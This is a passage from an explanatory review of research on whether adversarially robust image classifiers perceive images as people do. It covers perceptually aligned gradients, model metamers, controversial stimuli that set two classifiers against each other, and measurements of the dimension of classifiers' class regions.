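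In experiments they called exploratory, Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals when made with ordinary networks, but often looked like examples of another class when made with robust ones. Gaziv and colleagues later measured this effect in people.

Such gradients also appear in networks made robust by randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training, according to *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). Randomised smoothing averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the link in the other direction by training classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people. The classifiers became significantly more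 robust.

More robustness does not always improve the gradients, however. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of real images. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. Gradients also show only what a network responds to. Finding out what it ignores requires images that look different to people but produce the same response in the network.

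### Images that look the same to a network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, searched for such images. They used the same matching method as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild training images. If R(x) lists the activations in the last layer before the output, the method changes a starting image x₁ by the δ that minimises

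‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

the ℓ2 distance from the activations of a target image x₂. Suppose x₁ shows a dog and x₂ a fish. With an ordinary network, the altered dog still looks like a dog, although its activations nearly match the fish's. With a robust network, the altered image comes to look like the fish. This worked even when the target belonged to a class that was absent from the training data. If the researchers forced the image to stay close to the dog, they could no longer match the robust network's activations for the fish.

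Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked online workers instead. The researchers changed random pixels until the network's activations matched those for a target photograph, then asked workers whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original random pixels. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, workers chose the photograph 99.5% of the time when the network was adversarially trained and 5.3% when it was not. Among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the figure ranged from 39% to 99%, depending on the network's design.

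A search that starts from random pixels may miss the worst cases, so Nanda and colleagues added a reward for making the result look different from the target. For almost every network, including the robust ones, the search then found matching images that seemed to have nothing in common with the target. The 99.5% therefore depends on how researchers search. But the near-zero scores may exaggerate the mismatch, because the team measured the difference with LPIPS, the learned distance that small changes can distort, and did not show these images to the workers.

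*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough human tests. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made model metamers from random noise and asked people to sort them into 16 categories.

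For ordinary networks, metamers from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people recognised them at little better than the chance rate of about 6%. Adversarial training made these metamers significantly easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

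More robust networks did not reliably resemble human vision more closely. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two networks with other defences were about equally robust, but one's metamers were much more recognisable.

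A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or the reverse, because the two properties rule out different mistakes. A robust network gives the same answer when an image changes in a way that makes no difference to people, while a network with recognisable metamers responds differently to a photograph and to something people would call noise. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same answer is robust but does not distinguish cats from noise.

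Many of these confusions are specific to one network. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and across all the networks tested, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people recognised. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation, since images matched to several networks at once became recognisable even at late stages. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some, but not all, of the confusions specific to each network.

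### Images on which two models disagree

Metamers test one network at a time, but Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, devised a way to compare two directly. A controversial stimulus is an input designed to make two models confidently give it different labels. At least one model must be wrong, whatever the correct label is, so the researchers can search for these images without knowing that label or limiting how much the image may change. People judge only the finished image.

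Suppose the search wants model A to see a 3 and model B to see a 7. The score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability for 3
- 1 minus A's probability for 7
- B's probability for 7
- 1 minus B's probability for 3

If A gives 0.95 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, while B gives 0.80 to 7 and 0.15 to 3, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the score is the lowest, 0.80. (The models rate each class separately, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.) The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

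Controversial images are made so that two classifiers confidently disagree about what they show. When both classifiers were ordinary ones, people saw no digit or object in the images. On CIFAR-10, 60 people rated how likely each of the ten classes was for controversial images and ordinary photographs. The two adversarially trained networks predicted these ratings better than three ordinary networks did.

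The hybrid model JEM-20, which learns which images are typical as well as how to label them, predicted human judgments best overall. Its lead over the adversarially trained networks came from ordinary photographs, since the difference on controversial images alone was not significant. On handwritten digits, the best model was fully generative, which means it learns what each digit looks like and picks the one that best explains the image. No model on either task predicted people's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

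### Robust models against one another

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied this test to ImageNet using four adversarially trained classifiers. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were trained against changes of up to 4/255, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

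Earlier images that set two robust networks against each other had often been unrecognisable. This makes them a weak test of category boundaries, because classifiers learn to tell cats from trucks, not cats from noise. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched through the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels directly. For two classifiers and two different target classes, A and B, the search minimised

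−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the first and second classifier. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give about 0.21, while 0.99 and 0.1 give about 2.31, so the search had to satisfy both classifiers. It tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

The eight target classes were bird, frog, golden retriever, lion, container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane, which form 56 ordered pairs. There were three images for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, and with six classifier pairs this made 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images with no time limit, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

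People's choices matched those of the classifier an image was made with 51.3% of the time for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority vote of the other people who saw the image predicted a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time.

The two classifiers behind an image always choose opposite labels, and a person can choose only one of the two, so every judgement matches exactly one classifier. The first four figures must therefore average 50%, however well or badly the classifiers resemble people, and they don't show that each classifier was guessing. Even if all four classifiers agreed with people on 95% of the generator's images, the search would still look for disagreements among the rest, and the average would still be 50%.

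However, the scores could have been unequal. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, the share of judgements matching either classifier stayed between 42.1% and 57.9% in the six direct comparisons, and none differed significantly from an even split.

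Agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten people classified the same way, and on judgements people said they were certain of. The same arithmetic pulls these figures towards 50%, so they add little evidence about how much each classifier differs from people. They do rule out the possibility that one classifier would have matched people better if the images had been clearer.

A measure that includes confidence does not have this constraint, because one classifier can be more confident on the images it gets right while another is equally confident on every image. The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation to people's judgements. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero. The transformers' scores were not significantly above zero.

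People largely agreed on what the images showed, yet for each image at least one robust classifier rated the other class as more likely, often with high confidence. The search found such images for every pair of classifiers.

### Classifiers outside the contest

Classifiers that the search did not target give better evidence about the size of the mismatch, because nothing forces their scores to average 50%. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images made with the other three. They also tested 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to make or select the images.

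| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers, on images made with it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers, on images made with the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| The 17 outside classifiers, on average | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.9% |

Even the best outside classifier agreed with people only 73.2% of the time. Ambiguous images do not easily explain the 14-point gap between 67.3% and 81.3%, because people saw the same images and had the same two choices. The outside classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share one alternative way of dividing up the images.

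But the choice of images favours people in one respect. The search selected images on which robust classifiers disagreed, and the outside classifiers had similar training. If researchers could search for images that divide two particular people, agreement between people would presumably fall too. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images that are unusually hard for robust classifiers, and it could be smaller on a random sample of generated images.

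Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree better with humans. With so few classifiers, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but Feather and colleagues had also found no clear one among adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training may still improve agreement over ordinary training. Reznik and colleagues could not test this because all 21 of their classifiers were adversarially trained. Golan and colleagues did test it on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training helped.

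Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers which learn what images of each class look like may draw category boundaries more like people's, because this gives them a training signal for images unlike the photographs. Golan and colleagues' results with small images support the idea, but nobody has yet tested it with controversial images on ImageNet.

### The set of images a network calls a cat

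Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch over the whole space of images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{x : p(cat | x) > 0.9}.

They sample this set by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until that probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how many dimensions the resulting images occupy.

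Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation in one direction is uncorrelated with variation in the others:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Two directions that each have a variance of 1 give 4/2 = 2 dimensions. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction.

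CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the participation ratio can be at most 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs filled about 20.

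Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if the cat set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image of a dog or truck lies close to it. They predicted that robust networks would have sets with fewer dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and it also fell as robustness rose on ImageNet. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250.

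The samples give more direct evidence of how these networks differ from people. Samples from an ordinary network look like noise, and so do those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. Some samples of horses, dogs and deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy are recognisable, and these come from its lowest-dimensional classes, with participation ratios between 80 and 140. Most samples from robust networks still look like noise, which agrees with the metamer results.

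### What the number of dimensions can explain

The comparison with people has a weakness because it uses photographs to represent everything a person would accept as a cat. People also recognise drawings of cats and photographs with visible noise. Weak random noise can move a photograph in any of the 3,072 directions, and people still see a cat. In the strict geometric sense, the set of images people accept as cats therefore has 3,072 dimensions too, as does the cat set of any network that stays confident under every change within the budget.

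The participation ratio is less sensitive to weak noise, so the size of the error depends on how much noise people tolerate. Suppose cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, which gives a ratio of 10. Adding noise with the same total variance, spread evenly over all directions, doubles the sum of the variances but hardly changes the sum of their squares, so the ratio rises to about 40. If the noise has three times the total variance of the photographs, the ratio reaches about 150.

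No plausible amount of noise would bring the human figure near 3,060, so the contrast with ordinary networks holds, though the contrast with the most robust networks is less certain. A fair comparison would sample both sets the same way, for example by starting from noise and stopping as soon as a person confidently saw a cat.

The sampling method also affects the correlation with robustness. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to classify a noise image as a cat, so its samples are almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's figure. A robust network requires a larger change, and its gradients follow visible patterns, so its samples are less like noise and the ratio falls. Robustness could therefore lower the measured dimension, rather than low dimension causing robustness, or adversarial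 training could cause both.

Salvatore and colleagues' second test has the same problem. They found that random images lie further from the sets with fewer dimensions, but a search that barely moves an image will give both a short distance and a high dimension.

The causal argument relies on a simplified model in which the cat set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension grows from very low to the maximum, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 7. The largest change allowed under the usual limit of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, so even a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be about four times as far away as such an attack could reach. More dimensions can bring a set closer in this model, but something else must account for the remaining distance.

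None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of these sets. If researchers could reduce the dimension without adversarial training, and the resulting network withstood attacks tailored to it, they would have much better evidence that low dimension causes robustness.
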